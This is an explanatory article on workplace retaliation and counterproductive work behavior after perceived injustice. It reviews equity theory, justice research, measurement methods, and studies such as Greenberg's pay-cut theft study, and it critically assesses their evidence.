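# Retaliation and counterproductive work behavior after perceived injustice

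## What counts as unfair treatment and as retaliation at work

Retaliation at work is harm that a worker does to an employer, or to people in the organization, to punish them or get even for treatment the worker considers unfair. Some of it is theft or sabotage, but much of it is minor, such as not passing on a message or spending an afternoon pretending to be busy. Psychologists study it as part of a larger field, counterproductive work behavior, and they start by asking what people consider unfair.

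An early case comes from a chain of supermarkets. At each checkout a "ringer" worked the cash register and a "bundler" packed the bags. Ringers had higher pay and status, and the staff thought of bundlers as working for them. In rush hours the stores hastily paired many part-timers, so a college man of 21 might have to pack for a high school girl of 17. One young woman told a researcher that she deliberately slowed down when she had to bundle for a ringer of lower social standing than her own. The psychologist J. Stacy Adams retold the case in *Toward an Understanding of Inequity* (1963) and reported labor figures for two stores that the researcher had examined closely. The store with more mismatched pairs needed 3.85 hours of labor for every $100 of sales, about 27% more than the 3.04 hours needed at the other.

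### Three kinds of justice

In this research, perceived injustice is a worker's own judgment that an outcome, a procedure or personal treatment was unfair, whether or not others would agree. Adams mentions bank clerks born in Paris who worked beside clerks from the provinces and did the same work for the same wages. The Parisians were dissatisfied because they thought a Parisian upbringing deserved extra money. The bank's managers knew where the clerks came from but thought it irrelevant.

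Fairness judgments differ in what they are about. Distributive justice is the fairness of what a person receives, such as pay. Adams describes a utility company where ledger clerks had more experience and did more responsible work than the cash posters in the same room, yet both groups earned the same weekly wage. The ledger clerks felt they should get a few dollars more.

Procedural justice is the fairness of the way an organization makes a decision. A firm that bases bonuses on an attendance record full of errors, and hears no appeals, is procedurally unfair even if a particular bonus is correct. The idea began with research on legal disputes in the 1970s, when John Thibaut and Laurens Walker found that people would give up control over the verdict as long as they kept control over presenting their case (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001, *Justice at the Millennium*). Gerald Leventhal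 and colleagues then applied the idea to workplaces and set out six tests. A fair procedure treats people alike over time, keeps out bias, uses accurate information, allows for correction, meets ordinary ethical standards and takes account of the views of the groups it affects.

Interactional justice is how fairly superiors treat and inform a person when carrying out a decision. For example, two workers may lose the same bonus under the same rule, but one hears the reasons from a manager who is clearly sorry, while the other finds out from a payslip. Some researchers further divide interactional justice into respectful treatment and adequate explanation.

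### Equity theory

Adams's equity theory is an account of distributive justice. A worker brings inputs to a job, such as effort, training and seniority, and receives outcomes, such as pay, status, interesting tasks or a good parking space. The worker's own view determines what counts as either. An input is anything the worker thinks deserves a return, and a new office carpet provided instead of a raise may not count as an outcome if the worker doesn't value it.

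The worker then looks at someone else, usually a coworker. In 1963 Adams described the comparison in words. The familiar version dates from 1965, and Cropanzano, Byrne and colleagues (2001), in *Moral Virtues, Fairness Heuristics, Social Entities, and Other Denizens of Organizational Justice*, summarize it as a comparison of two ratios. With outcomes on top, equity holds when

own outcomes ÷ own inputs = other's outcomes ÷ other's inputs.

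If the left side is smaller, the worker feels underpaid. If it is larger, the worker should also feel some unease, though Adams thought people would accept a good deal of overpayment as good luck.

Suppose two warehouse workers each earn $800 a week for 100 units of effort, a pay-to-effort ratio of 8.00. The employer cuts the first worker's pay by 15%, to $680, and leaves the second worker's pay unchanged. The table shows how various responses change the comparison between the two ratios.

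| First worker's response | Own outcomes | Own inputs | Own ratio | Comparison ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | $680 | 100 | 6.80 | 8.00 |
| Recover $120 a week, by a raise or by taking goods | $800 | 100 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Work 15% less | $680 | 85 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Get the coworker to do about 18% more | $680 | 100 | 6.80 | 6.80 |
| Compare with someone elsewhere who earns $680 for the same effort | $680 | 100 | 6.80 | 6.80 |
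| Quit | none | none | none | no longer relevant |

Adams's examples of raising outcomes are a pay increase and extra perks. Stealing from the employer also raises a worker's outcomes, which is the idea behind Jerald Greenberg's later study of theft during a pay cut. Effort is the input a worker can most easily reduce, since nobody can return a degree or ten years' seniority, so Adams expected lower productivity to be an especially common response. He also allowed for private adjustments, such as deciding that a secure job is worth the missing $120.

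Absence is harder to place in this scheme. Adams grouped it with quitting, as a way to "leave the field", but its effect on the ratio depends on whether the day off is paid. In a five-day week, an unpaid day off leaves the ratio at 6.80 ($544 for 80 units), while a paid sick day taken in good health raises it to 8.50 ($680 for 80 units), above the coworker's.

If both workers take a 15% pay cut, their ratios fall together and neither has reason to envy the other. A worker who still feels unfairly treated must be comparing their pay with something else, perhaps the pay of workers at another firm or their own pay a month earlier. Adams's definition permits both comparisons. On how large a shortfall people notice, he cites Elliott Jaques's observation that British workers paid 10% below the equitable level already showed an active sense of grievance.

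The theory's main weakness is that it does not predict which response a person will choose. Four of the responses in the table close the gap exactly, and the arithmetic gives no reason to expect one over another. Cropanzano and colleagues list this among the standing criticisms, along with the theory's neglect of procedures and its focus on material rewards. Adams partly addressed the problem by noting that circumstances rule out some responses. Rigid wage scales prevent a raise, and slow work is risky where the employer enforces a minimum output. Even so, a person who wins a raise or switches to a less well-rewarded comparison has done the employer no harm, so a sense of injustice alone does not predict harmful behavior.

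### Counterproductive work behavior and retaliation

Counterproductive work behavior is deliberate conduct by a worker that harms the organization or people in it, whatever the motive. Accidents and honest incompetence fall outside it. Spector, Fox and colleagues (2006), in *The Dimensionality of Counterproductivity*, divide it into five kinds, which Bauer and Spector (2015), in *Discrete Negative Emotions and Counterproductive Work Behavior*, illustrate with examples:

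- Theft, such as taking materials home without permission or lying to get pay for hours not worked.
- Sabotage, which means damaging or fouling the employer's property.
- Poor or slow work, where the worker deliberately does a task badly or fails to finish it. The technical name is production deviance.
- Withdrawal, or working less time than the job requires, for instance by coming in late.
- Abuse of others, from insults to blows.

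Poor or slow work and withdrawal are both forms of withheld effort. One more detailed list, in *Investigating the dimensionality of counterproductive work behavior*, has eleven categories, including misuse of information, unsafe behavior and drug use.

Skarlicki and Folger (1997), in *Retaliation in the Workplace*, defined retaliation as the subset of negative behavior at work that is meant to punish or get even for perceived injustice. For example, a cashier who steals $50 from the till to get back at her manager for unfairly docking her wages is retaliating, but one who steals it because her rent is due is not.

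Boredom is another motive that doesn't require a grievance. *When the bored behave badly (or exceptionally)* describes workers who look for stimulation and sometimes do harm in the process. Job insecurity and burnout are also associated with more counterproductive behavior, according to the research summary in QIC-WD's *Counterproductive Work Behavior*. Spector and colleagues found that motives seem to vary with the kind of act. Abuse and sabotage were most strongly linked to anger and stress, withdrawal was linked to boredom and being upset, and theft was not linked to emotion. The theft result is uncertain, because Bauer and Spector later found a clear link between theft and anger among 240 employed students.

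*Sabotage In The Workplace* (Ambrose, Seabright and Schminke, 2002) found that injustice was the most common cause of sabotage, but not the only one. The paper also separates retaliation from equity restoration, the attempt to get back what one is owed. Insulting treatment led more often to retaliation, and unfair outcomes to equity restoration. Most writers draw the line less strictly. Skarlicki and Folger spoke of both striking back and evening the score when they asked factory workers for examples of retaliation. In practice the two are hard to tell apart. The bundler, for example, may have been punishing the store or giving it only the effort she thought it had paid for.

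Skarlicki and Folger concede that nobody can observe intent and that many of the acts on their list also happen for other reasons. They still prefer the term "retaliation" to "deviance", which implies from the start that the employee's character is at fault. Some managers do act unfairly, and some retaliation may prompt changes an organization needs.

### How researchers measure it

The most common method is self-report, which means asking workers what they have done. Clark and Hollinger (1983), in *Theft by Employees in Work Organizations*, surveyed staff at 16 department store chains, 21 hospitals and 10 electronics manufacturers. Self-report can cover the widest range of behavior because only the worker knows about every long lunch and every stolen item. But it also gives workers a reason to lie, since they could lose their jobs for answering honestly.

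Some question formats protect the respondent. In the unmatched-count technique, one group reads, say, five harmless statements and a second group reads the same five plus a statement about stealing from work. Each person reports only how many are true. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.5, about half of the second group has stolen, though no individual has admitted it. Wimbush and Dalton (1997), in *Base Rate for Employee Theft*, used this technique and a related one that uses a chance device to hide each person's answer. For workers with access to cash or goods, both methods gave theft rates above 50%, depending on how much theft counts as more than trivial. Because researchers learn only the group's rate and not who stole, it is hard to connect theft with any one person's grievances.

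Researchers can easily make that connection with an ordinary questionnaire, but the same person then describes both the unfair boss and the bad behavior, and a bad mood that day can affect both answers. Coworker ratings avoid this problem, though Skarlicki and Folger chose them because workers may be reluctant to report their own misconduct when it could earn them a reprimand. But coworkers see only what happens in front of them. In *Does your Co-Worker Know What you're Doing?*, Fox, Spector and colleagues (2007) matched 136 employees' reports with those of a colleague. The two sources agreed on most of the main measures, but not on harm aimed at the organization, which is easier to hide than a quarrel.

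Company records do not rely on people to report their own behavior honestly, but they include only incidents that someone detected and wrote down. In a University of Cincinnati survey reported by BenefitsPRO (2015), 64% of small businesses had experienced employee theft, and only 16% of those owners had gone to the police. Rosenbaum and Baumer (1983), in *Measuring and Controlling Employee Theft*, attribute the shortage of reliable figures partly to firms that never used the records they already had. Stock counts also cannot distinguish employee theft from shoplifting or clerical errors, and they do not show the motive for a theft.

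In experiments, the researcher creates the unfairness and observes the response. Adams and a colleague ran one to test whether people who feel overpaid work harder to make up for it. They hired 22 male students to interview the public at $3.50 an hour, in what the students believed was a job lasting several months. The experimenters led half of them to feel unqualified for that wage, so the same pay felt like overpayment to one group and fair to the other. This design isolates the feeling of inequity in a way no survey can. But the job actually lasted two and a half hours, and researchers are not allowed to ruin someone's livelihood to study the response.

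### Correlations, meta-analyses and differences in differences

A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two things rise and fall together. In Bauer and Spector's survey, anger at work correlated .53 with abuse of others and .23 with sabotage. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, which is about 28% for abuse and 5% for sabotage. A correlation does not establish what causes what. Angry people may abuse their colleagues, or people who abuse their colleagues may get into fights that leave them angry. A third factor could also be responsible. Across the eight supermarkets, mismatched checkout teams and high labor costs went together almost perfectly, but a careless manager could produce both.

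When ratings of different kinds of justice are strongly correlated, it is hard to tell which kind people are reacting to. Colquitt and colleagues cite a study of federal employees in which ratings of distributive and procedural justice correlated at .72. With a correlation that high, people who resent their pay will usually resent the procedure used to set it too.

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, which reduces the influence of any single workplace. Colquitt and colleagues combined 183 studies and concluded that the kinds of justice overlap considerably, yet each adds something to people's overall sense of fairness. Pooling cannot correct a flaw that the studies share, and it has trouble separating the effects of study features that tend to occur together. In an earlier meta-analysis, harmful and helpful behavior at work had a correlation of −.54 in studies that asked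 raters whether they agreed with statements about a worker, but only −.23 in studies that asked how often the worker did each thing. The questionnaires also differed in content, which could have contributed to the gap. Spector, Bauer and Fox (2010), in *Measurement Artifacts in the Assessment of Counterproductive Work Behavior*, tested the effect of format by randomly assigning one or the other to 259 pairs of employees and supervisors. Asking for agreement strengthened the negative correlation in most comparisons, so part of the apparent opposition between harmful and helpful behavior came from the wording.

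Researchers who cannot assign anything at random often use a difference-in-differences comparison. The supermarket with more mismatched teams later had high staff turnover, after which its teams were better matched and its labor efficiency improved. The better-matched teams may have caused the improvement, or every store in the chain may have been improving. Suppose, with invented figures, that labor per $100 of sales fell from 3.85 hours to 3.45 in that store, and from 3.04 to 2.94 in a store whose teams had not changed. The second store's drop of 0.10 hours is an estimate of how much the first store would have improved anyway. Subtracting it from the first store's drop of 0.40 leaves 0.30 hours attributable to the better-matched teams. The stores can start at different levels, but this estimate is valid only if their labor hours would have changed by the same amount had neither store's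 teams changed. If the first store also got a new manager that month, any improvement she made would be wrongly attributed to the teams.

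## How unfair treatment leads to retaliation

Equity theory explains why a worker feels underpaid, but not why one underpaid worker asks for a raise and another wastes materials. Later researchers tried to explain the steps between the grievance and the harm. In the standard account, a worker receives a bad outcome, judges that it could and should have been better, blames someone for it, becomes angry, and then picks a response that the job allows. Suppose a hotel cuts a receptionist's hours in December. She may be unhappy without blaming anyone if bookings have collapsed, but if her manager has given the hours to his nephew, she can easily picture the schedule she should have had and knows whom to blame.

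### Imagining a better outcome

Robert Folger's referent cognitions theory covers the early steps from unfair treatment to retaliation. A referent cognition is a thought about how things might have turned out. Folger (1987), in *Distributive and Procedural Justice in the Workplace*, argues that people resent an outcome most when they can imagine a better one and when someone's improper conduct seems to have prevented it. They might compare their outcome with a coworker's or with what their employer promised.

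Folger borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Mr. Crane and Mr. Tees share a limousine to the airport and arrive 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. Crane's plane left on time, while Tees's left late, only five minutes before they got there. When asked who was more upset, 96% of people chose Tees, since he can easily imagine having caught his plane. Tees has nobody to resent if he set out too late, but if the driver took a wrong turn, Tees missed his flight because of someone else's mistake, and that starts to look unfair.

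In a 1983 experiment, Folger and colleagues tested whether people resent an unfair procedure more when it deprives them of a reward. Participants competed for a reward and lost under a scoring procedure that had no good justification. Some learned that they would have won under a fairer procedure, and others that they would have lost anyway. Those who would have won were significantly more resentful, although the scoring was equally improper for both groups.

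People at work rarely know what a fairer procedure would have given them, so they have to guess. Kahneman and Tversky found that when people imagine an event turning out differently, they tend to remove whatever was unusual about it. Folger quotes a letter from a professor who had been denied tenure and thought the university had applied inappropriate criteria. The professor wrote that his chances would otherwise have been significantly higher, but he did not insist that he would have succeeded.

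The same reasoning explains why a fair procedure can make a loss easier to accept. Folger suggests that people judge a procedure by the results they expect it to give on average. In one of his examples, six equally wealthy people must raise $60 and roll a die to decide who pays it all. Each faces an average cost of $10. The loser pays $60 but had the same chance as everyone else, and cannot claim that a fairer roll would have turned out better.

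### Blame and anger

Folger and Russell Cropanzano later developed these ideas into fairness theory. According to this theory, a person sees unfairness only if they answer yes to three questions. Would I have been better off if things had gone differently? Could the person responsible have acted differently? Should they have acted differently, by some moral standard?

In the main experiment in *Cognitions and Emotions* (Farthing, 2011), 174 students did data entry for a "supervisor" who was secretly working with the researchers. Farthing varied whether a student was assigned $10 or nothing, whether the supervisor chose the pay or read it off a chart, and whether the pay broke the rule that equal work earns equal pay. Getting nothing made students angrier only when the pay also broke that rule. Whether the supervisor chose the pay made no detectable difference.

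That last result fits poorly with a theory built on blame, but the test was weak. About 27% of the students could not correctly report who had set their pay, and Farthing left them out of the analysis. The rest could still have blamed whoever drew up the chart. The stakes were also low, since only one student in ten received money. Farthing cites more favorable evidence from Joel Brockner and colleagues, who found that outcomes and procedures affected people's commitment to their organization through judgments of responsibility.

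Farthing, citing Barclay, Skarlicki and Pugh (2005) among others, reports that research largely supports the link between injustice and anger. People direct that anger at whoever they blame. For example, two colleagues who lose their jobs on the same day may both be miserable, but the one who thinks the company broke its own rules has someone to retaliate against, unlike the one who thinks she wasn't good enough.

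People act on anger in different ways. They may petition or file a formal complaint if they believe they can change something. The sociologist George Homans proposed that people with less power than whoever wronged them will mostly restore justice indirectly. For example, an employee who depends on a manager for next month's shifts has good reason to retaliate in a way the manager won't notice.

### The manufacturing plant study

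If resentment needs both a bad outcome and improper conduct, then the two together should have a larger effect than their separate effects would suggest. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed 45 independent samples, including people who had faced layoffs, pay freezes and arbitration hearings. Outcomes usually mattered more when procedures were unfair, and people reacted especially negatively when a bad outcome followed an unfair procedure. Their table of results lists only studies that found a significant interaction on at least one major measure, so it is a better guide to the form of the interaction than to how often researchers look for it and fail to find it. Many of the studies also measured attitudes, such as trust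 in management, rather than harmful behavior.

Skarlicki and Folger measured behavior and separated formal procedures from personal treatment. They surveyed frontline employees at a nonunion manufacturing plant in the south central United States that had no history of worker unrest. Of the 240 employees, 167 gave usable responses. Employees rated the fairness of their pay, the company's procedures and their supervisor's treatment of them, each from 1 to 5.

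To build a measure of retaliation, the researchers asked two groups of seven shop-floor workers to describe retaliatory acts they had seen in the past 6 to 12 months. The groups described 27 incidents, and the researchers kept the 17 that both had mentioned. Randomly assigned coworkers from the same shift then rated how often each employee had done each act in the past month, from 1 (never) to 5 (six or more times). The average across all the acts was only 1.53. Gossiping about the boss was the most common, at 1.82, and talking back to the boss was the least common, at 1.19, which fits Homans's prediction. However, some less discreet acts also scored above the overall average. Disobeying a supervisor came second, at 1.79, and deliberately damaging equipment or the work process averaged 1.58.

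Workers who saw their pay, procedures or treatment as less fair tended to retaliate more. Retaliation had a correlation of −.44 with fair pay, −.53 with fair procedures and −.54 with fair treatment. The three kinds of fairness also interacted, so the effect of unfair pay depended on how fair the procedures and treatment were. The table compares a worker who finds the pay unfair (1.66, one standard deviation below the plant's average) with one who finds it fairly good (3.52, one standard deviation above). A standard deviation measures how widely scores typically spread around the average. Multiplying the 1.86-point difference between the two workers by the slope in each row gives the predicted gap in retaliation.

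| Procedures | Personal treatment | Change in retaliation per extra point of pay fairness | Predicted retaliation of the worker with unfair pay, compared with the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | −0.38 | 0.71 higher |
| Poor | Good | −0.11 | 0.20 higher |
| Good | Poor | +0.21 | 0.39 lower |
| Good | Good | −0.01 | 0.02 higher |

Only the slope in the top row differs reliably from zero. The estimated gap of 0.71 is large, at nearly a full standard deviation of the retaliation scores, but given the slope's standard error, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16 to 1.25.

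Skarlicki and Folger conclude that fair procedures and considerate treatment can substitute for each other, so that employees with a decent supervisor have less need of formal safeguards, and those with good safeguards can put up with a rude supervisor. The data give better support for good procedures making up for poor treatment than for the reverse. Where procedures were good and treatment was poor, the margin of error excludes a slope as steep as −0.38. Where procedures were poor and treatment was good, it doesn't, so a kind supervisor may have given little protection against the effect of unfair pay. The estimates for these mixed cases are imprecise partly because ratings of procedures and treatment correlated at .69, so few workers had one without the other. The weaker evidence for considerate treatment matters because Skarlicki and Folger suggest it is the easiest thing for managers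 to improve. They leave the question of whether training managers would reduce retaliation to later research.

The three-way interaction also explained little of the variation in retaliation. The three fairness ratings accounted for 39% of the variation, their two-way interactions added 26 percentage points, and the three-way interaction added 3. The reported test statistics are consistent with a sample of about 125 complete cases, fewer than the 167 usable responses, and interactions of this size are easy to miss or exaggerate in samples that small.

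Most employees also scored near the bottom of the retaliation scale. Two well-treated employees may differ in how tempted they are to retaliate and still both score "never", which would make unfair pay look harmless among the well treated. The survey also covered one plant at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether the unfair treatment or the retaliation came first. A worker who often wastes materials may get harsher treatment from a supervisor and a smaller raise as a result.

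### Four explanations of the harm

Even if unfair treatment comes first, workers might retaliate for several different reasons. In *Unbalanced, Unfair, Unhappy, or Unable?*, Liang, Nishioka and colleagues (2021) compare four explanations of why employees whose bosses mistreat them do harm at work. For example, a sales clerk whose manager ridicules him in front of customers might spend the next morning hiding in the stockroom and breaking open boxes.

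According to the stressor-emotion account, the clerk is trying to feel better. Ridicule is a stressor, a demand or event that a person sees as a threat to their well-being, and it produces anger, anxiety and other painful feelings. Breaking something may bring satisfaction, and hiding in the stockroom gets him away from the manager. If so, anything else that relieved these feelings should reduce the harm he does, even if the manager went unpunished and never apologized. A stressor that isn't unfair, such as a machine that jams all day, could have a similar effect.

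The social exchange account treats a working relationship as a running balance of benefits and harms. People return favors, and they also return injuries, often in similar measure. A clerk who retaliates after his manager insults him is returning an injury. This is the only account in which his response depends on the balance before the insult. Liang and colleagues point out that an employee who already owes the boss something, perhaps after performing badly despite patient coaching, might accept some mistreatment without retaliating.

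According to the justice account, that employee would still want to retaliate, because ridicule breaks a moral rule about how to treat people, whatever their past performance. This view is called deontic, from the Greek word for duty. It predicts anger even in bystanders who have lost nothing, and Farthing describes studies in which people gave up some of their own resources to punish someone who had treated others unfairly. It also predicts that compensation often won't settle an insult. People may accept money as a remedy for unfair pay, but they tend to want punishment for disrespect, which fits what Ambrose and colleagues found about sabotage.

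According to the self-control account, employees do harm because their restraint fails, not because the harm serves a purpose. Most employees sometimes feel like shouting at someone or going home early, but they hold back because they want to keep their jobs. Dwelling on an insult uses up the attention that restraint requires, so employees give in to urges they would normally resist. This explanation fits snapping at a customer better than it fits a theft planned over several weeks. It also implies that a sleepless night could have the same effect as a cruel manager, and that rest should help.

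### Comparing the explanations

Most studies had tested only one of these explanations. Liang and colleagues pooled 214 samples from 168 articles and tested all four together. After correcting for measurement error, they found that mistreatment by a leader, which included ridicule, bullying and other active hostility, correlated .51 with employees' counterproductive work behavior. They then estimated how much of that link passed through each proposed mediator.

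An indirect effect is the product of two links. Mistreatment correlated .53 with negative emotion. An increase of one standard deviation in negative emotion went with an increase of about .37 standard deviations in harmful behavior, holding mistreatment and the other mediators constant. Multiplying .53 by .37 gives the indirect effect of .196 in the first row of the table.

| Proposed mediator | Indirect effect when tested alone | Indirect effect when tested with the other three |
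|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | .162 | .196 |
| Poorer exchange relationship | .019 | .025 |
| Perceived interpersonal injustice | −.018 | −.030 |
| Exhausted self-control | .022 | −.048 |

Negative emotion was by far the strongest mediator, although researchers had studied it less often than the others. It was the strongest whether or not people in a country readily accept unequal power, but there were too few studies from countries where they do to test the justice account there.

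Perceived injustice explained surprisingly little of the link between mistreatment and harmful behavior. Its indirect effect was indistinguishable from zero when tested alone, and in the full model it had the wrong sign, as if a sense of unfair treatment made people behave slightly better. The correlations show why. Mistreated employees rated their leaders as less fair (−.64) and did more harm (.51), while employees who rated their leaders as fair did less harm (−.31). If fairness ratings were related to harm only because both were related to mistreatment, the correlation between them would be about −.64 × .51, or −.33. The observed correlation is almost the same, so the fairness ratings explain almost nothing about harm beyond what mistreatment already explains.

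Liang and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the justice account, but a weaker conclusion seems safer. An employee who reports that the boss ridicules people will almost automatically deny that the boss is polite and respectful, so the measures of the cause and the proposed mediator are nearly the same. A statistical model has trouble separating the two and may show an effect of mistreatment itself when employees are reacting to its unfairness. The analysis also covered only interpersonal justice, not unfair pay or procedures, and ratings of a leader's politeness do not measure whether an employee wanted to punish anyone.

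Exhaustion, used as a measure of weakened self-control, went with slightly more harm when tested alone, but with less harm once the model held negative emotion and the other mediators constant. Tired people are often upset as well (the correlation was .60), and being upset may lead to the harm. Tiredness by itself may leave people without the energy for acts such as sabotage. This explanation is speculative, and many of the studies measured general fatigue or emotional exhaustion, which are only rough stand-ins for weakened self-control.

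Most of the explanations predict some negative emotion, so its success does not show that employees do harm to make themselves feel better. The category included anger and contempt as well as anxiety and general low mood, and people who want revenge are usually angry. When Liang and colleagues placed negative emotion later in the chain, perceived injustice was associated with more negative emotion, which in turn was associated with more harm. The article reports the size of this path as .012 in the text and .034 in a table, but both are positive, as referent cognitions theory would predict.

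Looking at whom employees harm helps distinguish some of the explanations. If employees are paying back a supervisor, a damaged relationship with that supervisor should lead to harm aimed at the supervisor, while a bad mood could lead to harm aimed at anyone. The results partly support this. A poorer relationship with the supervisor accounted for a small effect on harm to the supervisor (.031), but a poorer relationship with the organization accounted for no reliable effect on harm to the organization (.005). Negative emotion accounted for much larger effects on harm to both the supervisor (.231) and the organization (.212). Employees may therefore be paying people back, but this may explain little of the total harm.

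Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. Liang and colleagues left out relationships that involved experimental manipulations, and researchers measured the variables at separate times in only 45 of the 214 samples. In 22 samples, they measured harmful behavior at least a day after mistreatment (three months on average), and the correlation was again .51. A passing bad mood is therefore unlikely to explain the whole link, but badly behaved employees may still be provoking their bosses.

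The four indirect effects in the full model add up to about .14, out of a total association of .51. The four mediators, at least as these studies measured them, therefore do not explain most of the link between mistreatment and harm. Imitation may explain some of the rest, though Liang and colleagues could not test it. Employees who watch a hostile boss prosper may conclude that hostility is rewarded and start to behave the same way.

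## Underpayment and theft

Surveys rarely show whether unfair treatment or bad behavior came first. A factory-wide pay cut avoids part of that problem because no single worker causes it by behaving badly. In *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, Greenberg (1990) studied such a cut by tracking how much stock went missing from three factories.

### A pay cut at three factories

The three plants belonged to one company and made small mechanical parts, mostly for the aerospace and car industries, in different areas of the midwestern United States. The workers had no union and had been with the company for about three years on average. After losing two large contracts, the company avoided layoffs by cutting everyone's pay at two of the plants by 15% for ten weeks. The third plant, Plant C, did not depend on the lost contracts, so its workers kept their full pay and served as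 a control group. One of the other two plants, chosen at random, got a good explanation of the cut, and the other got a poor one.

In Plant A, the company president met with the staff for about 90 minutes. The president showed charts of the company's cash flow, said the pay cut would prevent layoffs and would apply to the president too, and repeatedly expressed regret. The president spent about an hour of the meeting on questions. In Plant B, a vice president announced the cut in about 15 minutes, blamed the lost contracts without giving details, and offered to take one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane. Both speakers said the cut should last only ten weeks.

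Greenberg measured theft by shrinkage, the percentage of inventory that a company cannot account for through sales, known waste, normal use or depreciation. Headquarters staff who did not know the study's hypotheses checked the tools and supplies every week, outside working hours, for ten weeks each before, during and after the pay cut. Every other week, workers answered anonymous questions about their pay. Pay fairness scores in the table can range from 20 to 90, and higher scores mean that workers considered their pay fairer.

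| Plant | Pay | Shrinkage during the cut | Pay fairness before, during and after | Resignations during the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cut by 15%, good explanation | 5.7% | 61.2, 59.6, 56.0 | 1 |
| B | Cut by 15%, poor explanation | 8.9% | 56.9, 40.2, 57.4 | 12 |
| C | Unchanged | 3.7% | 61.3, 61.0, 58.0 | 0 |

Shrinkage did not differ reliably among the plants before or after the pay cut. During the cut it rose in Plants A and B, and it fell again when full pay returned. If both plants would otherwise have lost 3.7%, as Plant C did, the cut added 5.2 percentage points in Plant B and 2.0 in Plant A. The added loss was therefore about 60% smaller in Plant A, where employees received the better explanation.

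Equity theory predicts the rise, since stolen goods make up for lost wages. The fairness scores support this account in Plant B, where they fell by almost 17 points. In Plant A they barely changed during the cut, yet shrinkage rose significantly. Either the questionnaire failed to capture some resentment, or some of the extra loss had another cause, perhaps financial need, since even workers who accepted the cut as fair were earning 15% less.

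The 12 people who resigned from Plant B were almost a quarter of the 52 working there when the cut began. The fairness scores leave them out, because Greenberg used only complete sets of questionnaires. If they were among the angriest, the scores understate how unfair the cut seemed.

### How reliable is the factory study?

The best evidence in the study is that the losses rose and then fell again. A permanent difference between the plants, such as a more relaxed attitude to pilfering among Plant B's workers, would also have shown up before and after the cut. Whatever raised the losses must have started and stopped at about the same time as the cut. Greenberg had no weekly figures from earlier periods and concedes that seasonal changes could be responsible, but a seasonal change that affected all three plants would also have raised losses in Plant C.

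The evidence about explanations is weaker, because only one plant received each kind. Random assignment cannot even out the differences between just two plants. If Plant B's storekeeper had gone on leave for those ten weeks and the replacement had forgotten to lock up, losses would have risen and fallen on the same schedule, and all ten weekly counts would have been affected. Greenberg also mentions that the two workforces may have differed in how readily they believed the cut was temporary.

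Unrecorded scrap and clerical errors also count as shrinkage, and both could easily increase in a plant that loses a quarter of its workers in ten weeks. The criminologist Richard Hollinger, who worked with John Clark on the survey of theft in stores, hospitals and factories, has run a yearly survey of retail losses for two decades. Turnover, especially among managers, is the most consistent predictor of shrinkage in that survey, according to Hollinger (2013), in *What Is the Relationship between Wages and Employee Theft?*

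The lost contracts could also have distorted the percentages. A plant that loses $300 from a $10,000 inventory has 3% shrinkage. If its inventory falls to $6,000 and it still loses $300, shrinkage rises to 5% even though theft has not increased. This possibility is hard to rule out because the company did not give Greenberg the dollar value of the losses. However, smaller inventories would not explain why Plant B's shrinkage rate was higher than Plant A's unless B's inventory also fell more.

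Because the theft figures covered whole plants, Greenberg could not tell whether the people who felt most cheated were the ones who stole. Some may have resigned while others stayed and stole, or a few may have stolen a lot just before leaving. Greenberg also did not measure performance, so the study cannot show how many workers simply put in less effort.

Some of the published significance tests appear to have the wrong degrees of freedom. A test's result depends on this number, which here is the number of separate observations minus the number of averages calculated from them. Each plant had one theft figure a week for 30 weeks, so a comparison of its three periods should have 30 − 3 = 27 degrees of freedom. The article reports 27 for Plant B, but 52 for Plant A and 55 for Plant C. The figures for Plants A and C match the number of employees with complete questionnaires (55 and 58) minus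 3, although nobody had theft figures for individual employees. Plant B had 30 employees with complete questionnaires, so its 27 fits either count. The main test of whether the plants changed differently over time has 56 degrees of freedom, but the design implies 54.

If Greenberg only misreported the degrees of freedom, the error matters little. The p-value for Plant A, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the periods did not really differ, is about .03 with 52 degrees of freedom and .04 with 27, both below the usual cutoff of .05. If the analysis treated employees as separate observations of theft, the test results are also wrong, and the original data would be needed to find out by how much. The comparison of the three plants during the pay cut does have the expected 27 degrees of freedom.

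One table also contradicts the text. Employees rated how well they understood the basis of their pay, from 20 to 100. According to the text, the president's speech improved understanding in Plant A. In the table, Plant A's average stays at about 43, while Plant B's rises from 40.7 to 76.1. Someone most likely switched the two rows. The pay fairness rows agree with the text, and almost all of the 112 students who watched videotapes of both meetings thought the president gave more information and showed more remorse. Nobody can check the speeches again because the company insisted on destroying the tapes.

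The study appears to have no published reanalysis or direct replication. It is good evidence that losses rose with the pay cut in these plants, but it gives only a rough idea of how much a better explanation would help elsewhere.

### Information, courtesy and apology

The two speeches differed in several ways at once, including length, detail, warmth and the rank of the speaker. They also differed in substance, since only Plant A's workers heard that the cut would save jobs. Plant B's workers may have expected layoffs, which would be a good reason to resign and perhaps a reason to steal.

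*Stealing in the Name of Justice* (Greenberg, 1993) reports a laboratory experiment that separated the information in an explanation from the courtesy of the person giving it. Students did a task for pay. According to a short teaching summary, 1Cademy's *Greenberg's (1993) Study on Procedural Justice and Employee Theft*, those who got a curt, uninformative explanation of their pay were more likely to take extra money than those who got a full one. *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?* (Bobocel and Zdaniuk, 2005) reports that information and courtesy had additive effects, so explanations worked best when they had both.

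In an invented example, students take $2.00 too much after a curt and uninformative explanation. If information alone reduces this by $0.80 and courtesy alone by $0.60, the two together should reduce it by $1.40, to $0.60. If courtesy could simply replace information, it would add little to a full explanation. Skarlicki and Folger thought fair procedures and considerate treatment could replace each other in this way at the manufacturing plant they studied, so the experiment gives managers more reason to provide both than their study does.

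A polite message that gives no real reasons can make a bad outcome seem more unfair. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe a 2004 study by Skarlicki, Folger and Gee in which some people received a bad outcome with a polite message or an apology that contained no real reasons. They considered the outcome more unfair, and suspected more manipulation, than people who received no message. In another study, observers also thought a diversity policy less fair when they heard an inadequate excuse for it than when they heard none.

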